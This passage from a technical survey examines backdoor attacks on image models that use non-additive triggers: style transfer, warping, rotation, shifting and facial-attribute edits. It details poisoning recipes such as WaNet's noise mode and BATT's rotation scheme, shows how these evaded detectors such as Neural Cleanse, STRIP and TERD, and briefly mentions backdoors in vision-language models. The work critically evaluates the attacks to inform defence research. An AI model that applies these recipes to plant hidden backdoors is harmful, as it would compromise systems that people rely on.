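where the four w are weights and

- f₁ is the activation of the compromised neurons, which should be high
- f₂ is the change in the activations of all other neurons, which should be small
- f₃ is the structural similarity (SSIM) between the altered image and the original, which should be high
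- f₄ is the loss for the target label, which is low if the altered image activates the backdoor

In the purple example, the injector learns to tint images purple.

Finally, the attackers add the injector's images to the training set with their correct labels and retrain the model. A purple frog now has the label "frog", while a frog in the full sunrise style still has the target label. Purple alone no longer indicates the target label, so the network must use something else that the sunrise generator adds.

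The network may then learn another shortcut, so they repeat the process until the injector can no longer find a feature that works or they run out of computing time. On CIFAR-10, each round added 50 images per class. In their example, the first two rounds found mainly colour filters and the third found a subtler change. The injector is slightly simpler than the sunrise generator, which limits the features it can find. More complex shortcuts could remain in the model, and a defender with a more powerful search might find them.

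### Where the backdoor goes

Cheng and colleagues describe the effect on the network in two ways that don't quite agree. In their overview, the backdoor moves from a few neurons in the early layers to more neurons in the later layers, with each neuron less affected than before. Early layers mostly respond to simple features such as colours and edges, so one would expect training against simple features to move the backdoor to later layers.

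But they found that the number of compromised neurons in the VGG network trained on GTSRB fell from round to round, especially in the early layers. The number of neurons from which they could train a successful injector fell even faster. They report similar results for the other five models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

The two descriptions could both be true. A neuron counts as compromised only above a threshold, so a backdoor spread thinly over many neurons would produce a lower count. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the remaining neurons work in combination, which would explain why the injector could no longer use them individually. However, they trained the injector on one neuron at a time in this experiment, so the result doesn't show whether a search over groups of neurons would also fail.

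### Detectors and repairs

The success rates in the table are from before the retraining. For the six models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Cheng and colleagues also report success rates of 97.0% to 99.9% for the final versions. The retraining slightly lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where NiN ended at 89.9% and ResNet32 at 90.0%, almost 2 points below the original models.

By their own account, with details in their code repository, no detector they tried found any of the final models:

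- Neural Cleanse gave the nine models anomaly indices between 1.31 and 1.92, below its threshold of 2. Like a colour shift, the sunrise style needs a mask over the whole image.
- ABS detected none of the nine, including the five it had detected before the retraining.
- ULP, or Universal Litmus Patterns, uses a set of test images optimised so that clean and backdoored models respond to them differently. It missed all three models they gave it, two on VGG-Face and one on ImageNet.

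The ABS result is the best evidence that the retraining works, because it compares the same models before and after. But ABS had missed the other four models even before retraining, so retraining may not have been necessary for those. The ULP result is much weaker evidence. Cheng and colleagues optimised the ULP patterns on 500 clean and 500 backdoored models from a public competition, none of them attacked with DFST. They note that producing enough DFST models to include would have required too many resources. A defender who had DFST models to train on might do better.

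They also tried to remove the backdoor by adversarial training, in which the defender retrains the model on images with small pixel changes designed to mislead it. After the stronger of the two versions of this training, DFST's success rate was still at least 94.3% on all six models. On GTSRB, the success rate of an attack with a linear colour filter fell from about 99% to between 41% and 44%, while that of a pasted patch was unaffected. So how well a backdoor survives adversarial training depends on more than whether its trigger is additive.

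Altering the image before classification generally did little to weaken the attack, as one would expect for a trigger that has no position. Flipping left the success rate at 98% or 99%, and moderate changes of brightness, saturation and contrast left it at 97% or more. But shrinking the image by 4 pixels and padding it cut the success rate on a ResNet32 network from 99% to 88%, and strong noise cut it to 71%. The noise also lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 65%, so it would be a poor defence. Cheng and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that no alteration weakened the attack.

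### What the attacker needs

DFST requires control of training, because the attacker must repeatedly read the model's activations, train an injector on them and retrain the model. It takes modest computation. On a consumer graphics card, training the CycleGAN took about 5 hours, poisoning took 15 to 90 minutes and retraining took 1 to 2.5 hours, for a total of at most 9 hours.

A data-poisoning attacker could still put restyled images into a training set, but could not control what the victim's network learned from them. The resulting network would probably resemble the models before retraining, and ABS detected five of those nine. The attacker might also use a surrogate network to make purple images and add them to the training set with correct labels. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, and the victim's network might learn a different shortcut.

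A style trigger is also less convenient to use than most other triggers, because the attacker must run each image through the generator before the classifier receives it. This requires access to the digital file, which a sticker or a coloured lens does not. A photograph taken at a real sunrise might activate the backdoor, which would help the attacker in the physical world but could also expose the attack by accident. The experiments used only generated images, so they don't show whether real photographs would activate it.

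### Style triggers in image generators

Newer tools such as diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step, make restyling easier. *Gungnir* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used one to restyle photographs after Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, with an add-on called IP-Adapter that takes the style from a reference picture. However, the attack targeted diffusion models that make a new picture from a user's starting image, not classifiers. The backdoored model is meant to return a picture chosen by the attacker whenever the starting image has the *Starry Night* style.

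The attackers controlled training, and 5% of the training images were restyled. Ordinary training failed to plant the backdoor and damaged the model, so they changed what the network learns. A diffusion model normally learns to predict the noise ε in a noisy image

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

where x₀ is the clean image and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. For restyled images, Zhang and colleagues trained the network to predict xₜ − i instead, where i is the attacker's picture. When the model removes this supposed noise from xₜ, what remains is i.

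With this change alone, the model produced the attacker's picture for every starting image. High noise levels hide the style, so the network had learned to treat the noise itself as the trigger. The attackers fixed this by training the backdoor only at low noise levels.

The attack succeeded 61.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues compare this with 90% to 99.5% for three earlier attacks, which used altered noise, visible patches or special characters in the text, though these attacks targeted other kinds of input and, in some cases, other models. They attribute the lower rate partly to the difficulty of generating good images in a given style from only a starting image.

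Two detectors for diffusion models, Elijah and TERD, found none of the models backdoored with a style, even though Zhang and colleagues gave the defender 50 triggered images and the resulting outputs. The detectors had found at least 98% of the models backdoored with altered noise or patches. TERD treats a triggered input as a weighted sum of the image, the noise and a trigger. This is much the same assumption that Neural Cleanse makes, so TERD's failure on a style is unsurprising.

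The claim that triggered images are "perceptually indistinguishable from clean images" is harder to accept. A photo restyled as a Van Gogh looks visibly different, though a user of an image generator may have no reason to find this suspicious. The backdoor also activated when the user only asked for a picture in the trigger style. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage, but the style is so popular that innocent users would soon encounter the backdoor by accident.

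Other research uses the word "style" differently. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023), the style is the attacker's goal, and a trigger in the text makes the model produce, for example, a watercolour. In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023), a network redraws a cartoon such as Hello Kitty in the style of photographs from the target class, such as zebras. The attacker then pastes the result onto images, so the trigger is an additive patch.

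Vision-language models take an image and text as input and respond in text. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, write that existing attacks on these models rely mainly on visible pixel triggers or imperceptible changes to the image. One attack tested in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) uses a writing style as its trigger, rather than an image style. The attacker rewords the user's question in the language of the Bible.

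## Warping, rotation and translation

Unlike style changes, geometric triggers move parts of the image and keep its colours. The attacker can warp the image slightly, rotate it or shift it to one side.

The best-known geometric attack is *WaNet*, by Nguyen and Tran (2021), who also developed the input-aware attack. It is based on the idea that people quickly spot foreign content in an image, such as a patch or stripes, but are bad at noticing small changes of shape. Its trigger therefore moves existing pixels without adding new content.

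### How WaNet warps an image

The attacker first makes a warping field M, which holds a horizontal and a vertical displacement for each pixel, and then uses the same field for every image. The steps are:

1. Place a grid of k × k control points evenly over the image. Nguyen and Tran use k = 4, which gives 16 points.
2. Draw two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each point, one for each direction.
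3. Divide all 32 numbers by the average of their absolute values and multiply them by a strength s, normally 0.5. The average size of the displacements is then exactly s.
4. Interpolate between the control points to get a displacement for every pixel. Nguyen and Tran use bicubic interpolation, which produces smooth curves, so neighbouring pixels move almost together.
5. Shorten any displacement that reaches past the border, since it would leave a suspicious black area at the edge.

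To find the new value of the pixel in column i and row j, the software looks in the original image at the displaced position:

T(x)(i, j) = x(i + M₁(i, j), j + M₂(i, j))

where M₁ is the horizontal displacement and M₂ the vertical one. This position usually falls between pixels, so the software takes a weighted average of the four nearest.

Suppose one control point drew the numbers 0.54 and −0.225, and the average absolute value of all 32 numbers is 0.45. (All values here are invented, and the displacements are in pixels, as the paper's description implies.) Its displacements are

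- horizontal: 0.54 / 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.6
- vertical: −0.225 / 0.45 × 0.5 = −0.25

A pixel right beside this point, in column 10 and row 20, has practically the same displacements. Its new value comes from column 10.6 and row 19.75, which lies between four old pixels:

| Old pixel | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 10, row 19 | 100 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 | 10.0 |
| Column 11, row 19 | 140 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 21.0 |
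| Column 10, row 20 | 110 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 33.0 |
| Column 11, row 20 | 150 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 67.5 |

The new value is 131.5 and the old value was 110, so the residual is +21.5. In a patch of plain sky, where all four old pixels have the same value, the residual would be zero. The residual is therefore largest along edges and in textured areas.

Random numbers between −1 and 1 have an average absolute value of about 0.5, so at s = 0.5 hardly any pixel moves by more than about one pixel in either direction. Nguyen and Tran found the warp almost invisible when k was below 6 and s was below 0.75. If k or s is too small, the triggered images are nearly identical to clean ones. The network then treats them as a few mislabeled clean images, and the attack success rate falls.

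A half-pixel shift is proportionally smaller in a large photograph than in a small one. For several tests on ImageNet, *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) used a warping strength of s = 1 and a control grid of size k = 224. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, this grid gives each pixel its own random displacement, so the warping field is no longer smooth.

### Noise mode

At first, Nguyen and Tran trained their networks in the ordinary way, on clean images with correct labels and warped images with the target label. The attack worked well, but Neural Cleanse detected it. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, the pattern that forced the label "airplane" was shaped like an airplane and large enough to overwrite the image, while in the backdoored model some scattered points were enough. Nguyen and Tran concluded that the network had learned to respond to "pixel-wise artifacts" rather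 than to the warp.

They don't say exactly what these artefacts are, but interpolation is the likely source. A new pixel sampled exactly at an old pixel's position stays sharp, while one sampled at the midpoint of four old pixels is their average, which is slightly blurred. With a fixed field, the blur appears in the same places in every triggered image. A network could detect this blur with a few local filters, without detecting any change in the object's shape. The purple tint in the sunrise attack was a similar shortcut.

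Noise mode removes this clue by adding a third kind of training image. The attacker handles each image in one of three ways, chosen at random:

- with a probability of 70%, leave it alone and keep the correct label
- with a probability of 10%, warp it with M and give it the target label
- with a probability of 20%, warp it with M plus a random extra displacement for each pixel, and keep the correct label

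Of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, about 5,000 then have the attacker's warp and about 10,000 have a noisy version of it. The extra displacements vary abruptly from pixel to pixel, so the noisy images are full of interpolation artefacts but lack the smooth warp. Most images with artefacts now have correct labels, so the network must learn something more specific to the attacker's field. After this training, the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered resembled the one it recovers from a clean model.

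The attack gave these results with a single target label:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy on noisy warps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| GTSRB | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| CelebA | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |

For CelebA, Nguyen and Tran combined three attributes (heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and smiling) into eight classes. The paper's text gives the clean accuracy on CelebA as 79.77%, slightly higher than the figure in its table. The attack doesn't depend on a particular warping field, since eight different fields on CIFAR-10 gave an average success rate of 99.40% with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. In the all-to-all version, the success rate was between 93% and 98% on the first three datasets and 78.6% on CelebA.

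Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who controls training. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* points out that WaNet changes only the training data, not the loss, schedule or network. An attacker who can alter about 30% of a dataset could therefore prepare all three kinds of image in advance. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses WaNet under this weaker assumption, as one of three data-poisoning attacks, and generates a new random field for each of 200 CIFAR-10 models.

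Poisoning alone doesn't always work as well as the original attack. In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran WaNet at a 5% poisoning rate to compare it with their own attack. It succeeded 96.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 67.7% on GTSRB. The poisoning rate was lower than in the original attack, which may explain part of the gap between the two versions of WaNet.

### Whether people notice the warp

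Nguyen and Tran took 25 traffic signs from GTSRB and made a triggered copy of each with five different attacks. For each attack, 40 people judged whether each of the 25 originals and 25 copies was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers. The participants had learned beforehand how the attack worked and what to look for. The table shows how often they were wrong.

| Attack | Errors on triggered images | Errors on clean images | All errors |
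|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Stripes (Barni and colleagues) | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| ReFool (reflection) | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

WaNet's trigger is much harder to spot than the others. But guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the participants recognised 61% of the warped signs, so the paper's claim that the trigger is imperceptible is too strong. In the two images they recognised most often, a round sign was not quite round and a straight edge was slightly curved.

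A warp is probably hard to hide in traffic signs, because people know that signs have straight edges and perfect circles. It would be harder to notice in a picture of a frog. An inspector who didn't expect a warp would presumably also do worse than these participants. On the other hand, the signs were only 32 pixels wide, and the warp might show more clearly in a larger picture.

### Why the standard detectors missed WaNet

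Neural Cleanse gave WaNet models trained with noise mode an anomaly index below 2 on all four datasets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the index was even lower than for clean models. Nguyen and Tran attribute this to the difference between warping and pasting a patch. That can't be the whole explanation, because in their own experiment Neural Cleanse flagged models trained with the same warp but without noise mode.

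STRIP found similar entropies for warped and clean images, because blending breaks the warp.

Fine-pruning failed on every dataset. No matter how many neurons Nguyen and Tran removed, clean accuracy was never much higher than the attack success rate, so pruning enough neurons to disable the backdoor would also have ruined the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

To test spectral signatures, Nguyen and Tran compared 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images, and the scores of the two groups overlapped completely. The warped images made up 19% of the sample, which should have made them easier to find. Citing their fine-pruning result, they suggest that in older attacks a few backdoor neurons dominate the difference between clean and triggered images, and that WaNet has no such neurons. The strong effect on a single channel that Tajalli and colleagues measured fits poorly with this explanation,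 although the two teams may have trained their networks differently.

The backdoored model's Grad-CAM heatmaps also looked like those of a clean model. Nguyen and Tran conclude that WaNet can "pass all the known defense methods". However, they did not test ABS or Universal Litmus Patterns, both of which they describe, and later detectors do find WaNet.

### Photographing the screen

Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly and still assigned the target label to 96% of the warped ones. Photographing a screen adds blur, glare and slight distortion, so the backdoor can't have required an exact copy of every pixel.

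The test provides little evidence about attacks on real objects, because the attacker had already warped the images by computer, and nobody can warp a whole street scene by half a pixel in front of a camera. Jiang and colleagues also showed, using JPEG tests, that the result does not hold for every kind of image processing.

### BATT: one angle or one distance

An attacker can easily rotate a real object, but Nguyen and Tran reject this kind of trigger. Objects often appear rotated or shifted in ordinary photos, so an image that the attacker has rotated may be identical to a clean image taken from a different viewpoint. A backdoor that responded to every tilted object would soon be discovered.

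Xu and colleagues get around this by tying the backdoor to one value of the rotation or shift. In BATT, which stands for "backdoor attack with transformation-based triggers", the attacker handles the training images in two ways:

- Rotate 5% of them counterclockwise by exactly 16° and give them the target label.
- Rotate each of the others by a random angle between −10° and 10° and keep its correct label.

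The random rotations serve the same purpose as WaNet's noise mode. They train the network not to predict the target label from a tilt alone. In the second version of the attack, the trigger is a shift of 6 pixels to the right, and the other images move by up to 3 pixels in either direction.

These changes are much larger than WaNet's. A rotation by θ moves a point that lies a pixels to the right of the centre and b pixels above it to

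(a cos θ − b sin θ, a sin θ + b cos θ)

On an image 32 pixels wide, a 16° rotation moves a point that starts 15 pixels right of the centre by about 4.2 pixels, from (15, 0) to (14.4, 4.1). Xu and colleagues assume that people find a tilted picture normal, but did not test this with human judges.

| Dataset | Trigger | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
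| CIFAR-10 | 16° rotation | 92.3% | 90.4% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6-pixel shift | 92.3% | 91.7% | 99.7% |
| GTSRB | 16° rotation | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.97% |
| GTSRB | 6-pixel shift | 97.5% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

A BATT attacker needs no control over training but does need access to the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 5%, which counts only the images with both the target label and the trigger. The attacker alters close to 100% of the images. BATT therefore suits an attacker who publishes a dataset better than one who adds a few images to someone else's.

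The patterns Neural Cleanse synthesised were meaningless for both versions, and heatmaps did not single out a trigger region. Fine-tuning the GTSRB models for 30 passes over the data had little effect, and pruning worked only after removing more than 95% of the neurons, which also ruined accuracy on clean images. Xu and colleagues also tried two stronger repair methods. NAD, which trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, left the attack success rate at 99.99%. MCR, which looks for better weights on a path between two models, lowered the rate to 62% for rotation and 64% for the shift. Both methods had reduced it to about 0.2% against BadNets.

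The network may not have learned the angle or distance itself. Rotating a square image leaves empty triangles in the corners, which standard software fills with black, and shifting it by 6 pixels leaves an empty strip along one side. A black strip in a fixed place is an ordinary additive patch. CIFAR-10 photographs have no spare margin, so Xu and colleagues had to fill these areas with something, but they don't explain how in the paper. The meaningless patterns from Neural Cleanse are weak evidence that the network didn't rely on such a patch, since that search can also miss a real one.

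The photographs of real signs are more convincing on this point because they have no empty corners. Xu and colleagues photographed traffic signs at several angles with an iPhone. The model labelled every photograph at the trigger angle as a 30 km/h speed limit and labelled the others correctly. Xu and colleagues don't report how many photographs they took.

### Rotating a real stop sign

A separate team, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), published a similar attack in *Just Rotate it* at about the same time. They avoided the black corners by rotating larger pictures and then cropping them. They left all other training images unchanged, so they could use much lower poisoning rates. With four rotated stop signs among about 39,000 training images, the network labelled 69% of stop signs at 45° as a 20 km/h speed limit. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the figure was 90%.

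For the physical test, they rotated a real stop sign, using a phone as a spirit level, and took 30 photographs at each angle. Only the sign was tilted in these photographs, whereas the background had also rotated in the training images. The network trained at a 0.05% poisoning rate assigned the target label to 94% of the photographs taken at 45°. It must therefore have learned to recognise the tilted sign without relying on the background.

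Neural Cleanse and STRIP did no better than they had against WaNet. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 0.09 and 1.03. STRIP, set to reject 10% of clean images, rejected at most 10.5% of the rotated ones, about the rate expected by chance.

Searching the training set for poisoned images worked better than it had against WaNet, but not reliably. Spectral signatures removed about 75% of the rotated traffic signs, along with 18% of the clean images. On a face dataset with a 90° trigger, the method found none of the poisoned images in three of five runs that differed only in the random starting point of training. A rotation can evidently leave a strong common signal in the activations, but whether the detector can isolate it depends partly on that starting point.

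### Natural-looking triggers and accidental activation

The attacker wants a trigger that looks ordinary to people but hardly ever occurs in ordinary pictures. These aims conflict, and Wu and colleagues' results at different angles show how strongly. The table gives attack success rates when the trigger had to work on images of any class. The column for the photographed sign uses the same models as the column before it.

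| Trigger angle | Faces, 0.1% poisoned | Traffic signs, 1% poisoned | Photographed stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.4% | 57.7% | 14.4% |
| 30° | 38.6% | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| 45° | 94.7% | 80.7% | 93.3% |
| 90° | 95.9% | 80.5% | 94.4% |

A 15° tilt is the least conspicuous of the four and the least effective. Wu and colleagues suggest that many clean images already have a slight tilt, so the network can't easily tell poisoned images from clean ones. BATT succeeded at 16°, probably because its attacker poisoned more images and supplied thousands of counterexamples at smaller angles. Xu and colleagues report that clean accuracy and attack success both fall if the trigger angle is too close to zero.

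A natural trigger harmed normal performance most in object detection, where a model draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels them. Wu and colleagues trained detectors to mistake tilted bottles for people. A detector without a backdoor found 85.7% of the upright bottles they had pasted into test images. With a 15° trigger and a 5% poisoning rate, the detector found only 58.3%. With triggers of 30° or more, it found at least 86%. A developer who tested the 15° detector on bottles would notice that something was wrong.

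Restricting the trigger to one angle helps only partly, because networks respond to a range of angles. A traffic-sign model with a 15° trigger responded most strongly at 20°, and one with a 90° trigger gave the target label at least half the time between 75° and 110°. Xu and colleagues found that BATT's success rate falls sharply away from the trigger value, but that some nearby values also activate the backdoor fairly often. They leave this problem for future work. The tolerance helps an attacker who tilts a sign by hand, but a sign bent by a passing lorry could also activate the backdoor.

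Accidental activation doesn't always expose an attack, since ordinary models also make mistakes on tilted objects. The detector without a backdoor missed 49% of bottles tilted at 30°. When Wu and colleagues trained it to miss tilted bottles, with a 1% poisoning rate, it missed 92%. A developer who saw a few of these failures might blame the tilt. The backdoor accounts for only part of the 92%, because the detector already missed many tilted bottles without it.

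Developers can train a network on randomly rotated images to make it ignore tilts. In the traffic-sign models with 1% poisoning, training with rotations of up to 30° in either direction cut the success rate of the 15° trigger from 57.7% to 0.7%. This would probably make BATT's 16° trigger less effective too, but Xu and colleagues did not test it.

Random rotation can also move the backdoor to other angles. With rotations of up to 45°, clean images cover the range from −45° to 45°, while images with a 30° trigger cover −15° to 75°, so only triggered images appear between 45° and 75°. In the experiment, the range of angles at which the trigger worked at least half the time moved from 25–45° to 65–80°, roughly as expected. The 90° trigger stayed effective, with a success rate of 73.6%, and its range widened to 60–135°. Rotating the training images by random angles from the full circle reduced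 the success rate to about zero for every trigger. Wu and colleagues argue that this would usually reduce accuracy, especially on traffic signs, where the meaning depends on an arrow's direction.

Accidental distortions are less likely to activate WaNet's backdoor. A camera is unlikely to produce a smooth field built from 32 random numbers, and the model still classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a noisy version of the field. But those images resembled the ones from noise mode, so the test doesn't show how the model would respond to a different smooth warp, such as the distortion from a cheap lens.

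*CIS-BA* (2025) directly measured accidental activation for another spatial trigger, the relative position of two objects, which activates a backdoor in an object detector. The backdoor activated in between 0.47% and 3.92% of video frames where the objects were not in the trigger arrangement. In the video that the researchers examined more closely, the false activations came from arrangements very close to the limits that the attacker had set.

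### Warping triggers since 2024

Much recent work applies WaNet to new kinds of model. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) planted it, with noise mode, in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The attacker used prompt tuning, which adapts CLIP to a task by learning a few input vectors. On classes used in tuning, the attack succeeded 80% to 99% of the time across eight datasets. Results varied more on new classes. The success rate was 98% for flowers but fell from 87% to 44% for satellite photographs, so the response to the warp doesn't always carry over to new classes.

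*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) used the warp against models that keep adjusting to the images they receive after deployment. The attack succeeded 80.8% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the adaptation method. Such models are meant for images with unusual blur, noise or distortion, so a warped image is even less suspicious.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A Robust Attack*, propose a different geometric trigger because they find WaNet's irregular lines on road signs too visible. They shift an image several times and blend the N shifted copies into the original:

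T(x) = (1 − Nα)x + αx₁ + … + αx_N

The result looks like a photograph from a moving camera, with a faint ghost beside each object. Although the last step is a blend, the trigger is non-additive because the blended pictures come from x itself. For example, if the row (40, 80, 120, 160) is shifted one pixel to the left, with the last value repeated, and blended into the original at α = 0.2, the residual is (+8, +8, +8, 0). In a row that darkens from left to right, the same blend would darken the pixels.

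The ghost moves with its object, so cropping or rotating the image leaves most of it intact. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time after random alterations of this kind, compared with about 20% for BadNets and blending. But when Li and Gao changed the labels of the poisoned images, all six repair methods they tried cut the success rate from 98.6% to about 25% or less. These figures need independent confirmation because the preprint is unfinished and gives conflicting poisoning rates, and its CIFAR-10 models have only about 80% clean accuracy.

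## Facial attributes as triggers

Facial attributes such as a smile, apparent age, hairstyle or makeup can serve as triggers. If an attacker chooses a broad smile as the trigger, a backdoored face recogniser identifies everyone who smiles broadly as the same person. Software has to find the mouth before it can add a smile, whereas a warp or a colour shift follows a rule that doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

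### Why the pixels differ on every face

A smile widens the mouth, exposes the teeth and creases the cheeks. The positions of these changes depend on the size and angle of the face, and their colours depend on the skin and the lighting. Adding the same fixed pattern to images of two different people therefore cannot make both of them smile.

Image generators allow a more exact description. StyleGAN, for example, is a network G that turns a list of numbers w, called a latent code, into a picture of a person who doesn't exist. Some directions in the space of codes correspond to attributes, so adding a multiple of the "smile" direction to a code makes the face smile. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, use such a direction t as a trigger:

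clean face = G(w), triggered face = G(w + t)

The attacker adds the same t to every code, so the trigger is additive in the latent space. But G is non-linear, so the residual G(w + t) − G(w) depends on w. Suppose a toy generator has a code of two numbers, skin brightness b and mouth opening m, and gives a lip pixel the value b(1 − m). Raising m from 0 to 0.5 changes this pixel from 200 to 100 on a light face (a residual of −100) and from 100 to 50 on a dark one (−50). Similarly, the constant step in HSV became a varying step in RGB.

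### Photo filters and facial movements

*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) tested triggers made with editing software and triggers people make with their own faces. The two experiments used different data, networks and goals.

For the first, they used FaceApp, a phone app whose filters make a face look older, younger, made-up or smiling. They applied the filters by hand to photographs of ten celebrities from VGGFace2, a large face dataset, and trained a network from scratch. The attack was one-to-one, meaning that the trigger had to work only for one chosen person, whom the network should then mistake for another.

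For the second, they used CelebA photographs in which people already smiled, arched their eyebrows, narrowed their eyes or slightly opened their mouths. They gave these photographs the target label and used expressionless faces as the clean images. This time the trigger had to work for everyone. They had in mind an automated passport gate, where travellers have to take off hats and glasses but can still move their faces. The table gives the results at the higher of the two poisoning rates they tried.

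| Trigger | Reported poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-age filter | 15% | 90.4% | 85.0% |
| Young-age filter | 15% | 93.4% | 94.7% |
| Makeup filter | 15% | 93.4% | 68.4% |
| Smile filter | 15% | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Natural smile | 50% | 94% | 90% |
| Arched eyebrows | 50% | 86% | 70% |
| Narrowed eyes | 50% | 94% | 60% |
| Slightly open mouth | 50% | 96% | 80% |

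The 50% seems to be a share of the images with the target label, which consisted of 20 poisoned photographs and about 20 genuine ones. The poisoned photographs would make up about 9% of the whole training set.

These success rates are very uncertain. Sarkar and colleagues tested each facial movement on only ten photographs, one from each class, so one of the ten probably already showed the target person. The figures for the filters match fractions such as 18 out of 19, so those test sets were probably small too. The experiments show that such backdoors are possible but can't establish which attribute works best.

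The claim that the filters are imperceptible is also weak. The researchers tested it by comparing 64-bit fingerprints, calculated from tiny greyscale copies of the photographs, rather than by asking people to judge the images. They found that 92% to 97% of the bits stayed the same after filtering, but wrinkles and lipstick mostly disappear in such small copies. Even adding purple sunglasses left 84% of the bits unchanged with one fingerprinting method and 92% with the other.

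Most of the standard detectors did poorly:

- STRIP, set to reject 1% of clean images, caught none of the filtered faces and at most 30% of those with a facial movement.
- Activation clustering picked out 68% of the images with the smile filter and 60% of those with an open mouth, but at most 10% for the other six triggers.
- Neural Cleanse named the wrong target label in seven of the eight models. A defender who only wanted to know whether to reject the model might still have found the warning useful.

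The researchers did not run ABS, because its public version worked only on CIFAR-10 models. They argued from its design that it would fail.

They also tried the first stage of NNoculation, a defence that retrains the model on noisy images. For narrowed eyes, this cut the attack success rate from 60% to 20% and left clean accuracy at 92% or more. They count this as a failure because the defence is supposed to bring the rate below 10%, but there were only ten test images, so a 20% rate is two images.

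### An edited hairstyle with correct labels

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, tried to make a clean-label attack work with a trigger whose pixels differ from image to image. Restricting WaNet and ISSBA's hidden noise to images of the target class was not enough. Even with 80% of that class poisoned, neither attack succeeded more than 2.2% of the time on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

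Their explanation for the failure is that the trigger, as in other clean-label attacks, has to compete with the real features of the target class, and a pattern that varies between images is harder to learn than a fixed one. When they took the residual from one WaNet or ISSBA image and added it to all the other images, the attack success rate rose at every poisoning rate they tried. An attacker could compensate by strengthening the varying pattern, but people would soon notice it, because it looks like noise and is unrelated to the picture's content. A hairstyle is part of that content, so the attacker can change it a great deal without arousing suspicion.

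The BAAT attack follows from this argument. The attacker takes photographs of the target person, Tom, and edits 80% of them with HairCLIP, an existing network that changes only the hair. The edited photographs show Tom with a purple hi-top, a haircut that is short at the sides and tall on top, and are still labelled "Tom". The victim trains a network on the photographs in the ordinary way. To use the backdoor, the attacker edits a photograph of Tina with the same software to give her the same hair, and the trained network identifies her as Tom. The attack relies on the victim not knowing what Tom's hair really looks like.

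The face experiments used 20 people from VGGFace2. For ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues used an oil-painting style as the trigger instead of a hairstyle. The table gives success rates for these attacks, all of which used correct labels.

| Attack | Faces, VGG-16 | Faces, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 14.5% | 9.9% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| ISSBA | 4.7% | 4.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
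| Fixed adversarial noise | 46.4% | 55.9% | 16.3% | 19.1% |
| BAAT | 78.2% | 80.6% | 66.4% | 59.3% |

BAAT lowered clean accuracy on the face images by at most 1.5 percentage points. Other hairstyles in purple or green also worked as triggers, with attack success rates between 74% and 87%.

The results show that an edited attribute can work with correct labels, but they only partly support the explanation. ISSBA also failed with changed labels at the same number of poisoned images, with success rates below 10% in every case, so its failure here is weak evidence about clean labels. With the warp at four times its usual strength, the clean-label version of WaNet reached a success rate of 60.0% on ImageNet with ResNet-18, slightly higher than BAAT's 59.3%.

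Zhu and colleagues reject the stronger warp because it visibly blurs the image. But purple hair and oil paint are visible too, and the researchers did not ask people which changes they would find suspicious. BAAT may have performed better mainly because its changes were large. A better test would compare an attribute with an unrelated pattern that changes the pixels by the same amount. The researchers' proof that varying triggers are harder to learn doesn't establish whether the size of the changes explains the result, because it covers only additive triggers.

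BAAT resisted some defences better than others. NAD left the success rate on faces at 76.3%, but MCR cut it from 80.6% to 17.6% without reducing clean accuracy. Shrinking and padding the image cut the success rate to 35.7% but also lowered clean accuracy from 77.2% to 67.6%. The conclusion that BAAT resists these defences "to a large extent" does not fit the MCR result.

### Makeup copied from other faces

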